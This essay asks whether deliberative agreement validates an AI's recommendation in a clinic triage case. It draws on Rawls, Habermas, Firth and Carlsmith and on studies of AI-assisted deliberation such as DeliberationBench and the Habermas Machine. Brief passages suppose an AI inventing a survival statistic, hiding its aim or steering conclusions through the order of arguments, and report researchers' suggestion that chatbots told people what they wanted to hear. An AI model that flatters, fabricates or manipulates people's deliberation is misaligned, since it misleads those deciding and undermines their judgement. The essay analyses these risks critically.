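Some parts of the decision about the isolation room are factual, such as how likely each patient is to recover or to infect others. The director can treat those parts like any other forecast. But suppose everyone accepts the same forecasts, and the AI recommends the young mother because she has more years to live and children who depend on her. If the doctors think it over and agree, no test can confirm that they are right.

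On one philosophical view, moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, so agreement is at best evidence of them. On another, an answer is right because people would accept it after good deliberation. On this second view, a suitable kind of agreement can't be mistaken, and several theories describe what that kind might be.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements, which exclude those she makes when she is upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that explain these judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. A doctor might accept the principle "save the most years of life", notice that it would always put the old last, and then either weaken the principle or decide that putting them last is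 acceptable. She continues until her judgements and principles fit together. People can use this method whether they think it creates moral truth or is only the best way to find it.

Jürgen Habermas thought the deliberation has to take place between people. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a discussion where nobody is excluded or coerced and people say what they mean. By that standard, the doctors alone couldn't settle the policy on the isolation room, because it affects patients too. Habermas later gave up a parallel view about factual truth but kept this one about moral rightness, so even on his account good discussion couldn't make a wrong diagnosis right.

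Ideal-observer theories use an imaginary judge instead. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an observer would approve of it if they knew all the relevant facts, could vividly imagine everyone's experience and had no personal stake.

Critics reply that people reject cruelty because of what it does to its victims, which suggests that good deliberation discovers wrongness instead of creating it. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium may only rearrange a person's prejudices, since a consistent bigot can reach it. Requiring better conditions for deliberation helps, because societies that endorsed slavery did not let enslaved people take part in the discussion as equals. But if defenders add a condition each time deliberation reaches a terrible conclusion, they seem to have a way of telling right from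 wrong that doesn't depend on deliberation.

### Reflection can end in different places

Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of herself would value, after learning more and reflecting longer. There are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values. The result could depend on which arguments she hears first, whom she talks to and which of her early conclusions she later treats as fixed. Asking her idealised self which way to use doesn't help, because different idealised selves may give different answers.

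Suppose one doctor first reads about hospitals neglecting old people. She decides that every patient deserves an equal chance of getting the room, and judges later arguments by that principle. Her colleague first reads about children who lost a parent, and comes to care most about years of life saved and whether a patient has dependants. Both could reflect for months, answer every objection to their own satisfaction and still disagree. If an AI chooses what each of them reads first, it may also determine their conclusions.

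A defender can reply that people might reach some conclusions whichever reasonable route their deliberation takes. The clinic could partly test this by giving doctors the same arguments in different random orders, and by having the AI argue for the young mother to some and for the old man to others. A conclusion that most doctors reach by every route has a better claim to be their considered judgement than one that depends on the route. But no experiment can try every route, and Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to choose which ways of changing her mind to trust.

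### Why deference and manipulation still matter

None of these theories treats just any agreement as correct. A doctor who enters the AI's answer because she is tired has not tested it against her other judgements, as Rawls's method requires, and has given no reason that Habermas's participants could examine. An AI that invents a survival statistic leaves her less informed than Firth's observer, and one that hides its aim breaks Habermas's requirement of sincerity. Fuchs adds in *Reason and Communication* that Habermas's work helps explain how money and power distort public discussion, which is relevant when a company owns the AI.

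The likelihood ratio therefore still applies if "right" means "would survive good deliberation". The director needs to know how often doctors agree with recommendations that would survive it and how often they agree with those that wouldn't.

People can also agree on a decision for different reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then had them choose between AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of their choices, people preferred an adviser that appealed to the value they ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what that value seemed to favour. If half the doctors at the clinic chose the young mother for her children's sake and half because she arrived first, they may disagree about the next patient, so the clinic should record their reasons as well as their decisions.

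### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

To measure that ratio, the director would need a record of what good deliberation produces. One candidate is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the resulting changes of opinion with those that follow a conversation with an AI.

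The study included 4,088 Americans and used 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. Each person talked to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody had told the models to persuade. A randomly chosen three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest talked about travel.

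About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

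Hewitt and colleagues take the match as a sign that the models had "broadly epistemically desirable effects". It is some reassurance, since an AI that pushed people in its own direction would probably have produced a weaker match. But the significance levels don't show how close the match was, and the researchers warn that the AIs may have changed people's minds in a different way. Even a perfect match could come from an AI that misled people towards the polls' conclusions.

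The AIs and the poll participants could also agree for reasons other than good reasoning. Both may have repeated the same expert opinion, and the models may have learned about the polls' published results in training. The polls also can't settle which recommendations are correct, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials and researchers are still studying why participants change their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), for example, links transcripts of small-group discussions at one such event to the changes of opinion in each group.

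The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the AI conversations didn't. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked to an AI, whereas they moved closer together after the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the AIs may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not confirm this. If so, people could have left more attached to their initial views, which good deliberation would have challenged.

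The experiment also compared averages, so it can't show whether any one person's agreement was well founded. And because the AIs acted as discussion partners, the experiment provides little evidence about an AI that argues for its own recommendation.

### An AI that writes what a group can accept

An AI can also help people deliberate with each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these and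 criticised the favourite, which the system then revised.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a trained but non-professional human mediator 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions, average agreement did not change.

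The designers built the system to maximise endorsement, so the endorsement it won is poor evidence that its statements were right about policy. It is much better evidence that the statements represented the group, as they were meant to. People may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The system did not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement.

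In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, groups shifted their opinions in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the AI's statements and these shifts. That makes AI bias a less likely explanation, but the test was too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include.

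Critics have questioned whether this counts as deliberation. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as proof that deliberation had worked. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system gives humans a secondary role. Its participants wrote to the AI and never argued with each other, which is quite different from the discussion Habermas described. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe says Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

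In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having them, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, though measures of who took part showed no improvement. In exploratory analyses, the facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. Asking only whether people agreed and found the process fair would not have revealed this shift.

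*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026) describes an experiment with more encouraging results. People who reflected with an AI before a group discussion changed their opinions earlier, but by the end they had changed no more than people in the other conditions.

### Deciding about the isolation room

The clinic could start by asking a panel of doctors, nurses and former patients to work out a policy without seeing the AI's recommendation. The panel should split into small groups that hear the medical facts and the best case for each patient, in an order that varies between groups. If most groups reach the same policy and the AI recommends it too, the director has some reason to think that people who deliberated well would endorse the recommendation.

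A second set of groups could then discuss the same choice with the AI, which would argue for the mother in half the groups and for the old man in the other half. If people mostly side with whichever patient the AI favours, their agreement gives the director no reason to adopt its recommendation. The clinic would still have to give someone the room, and might do better to let the panel choose or to draw lots.
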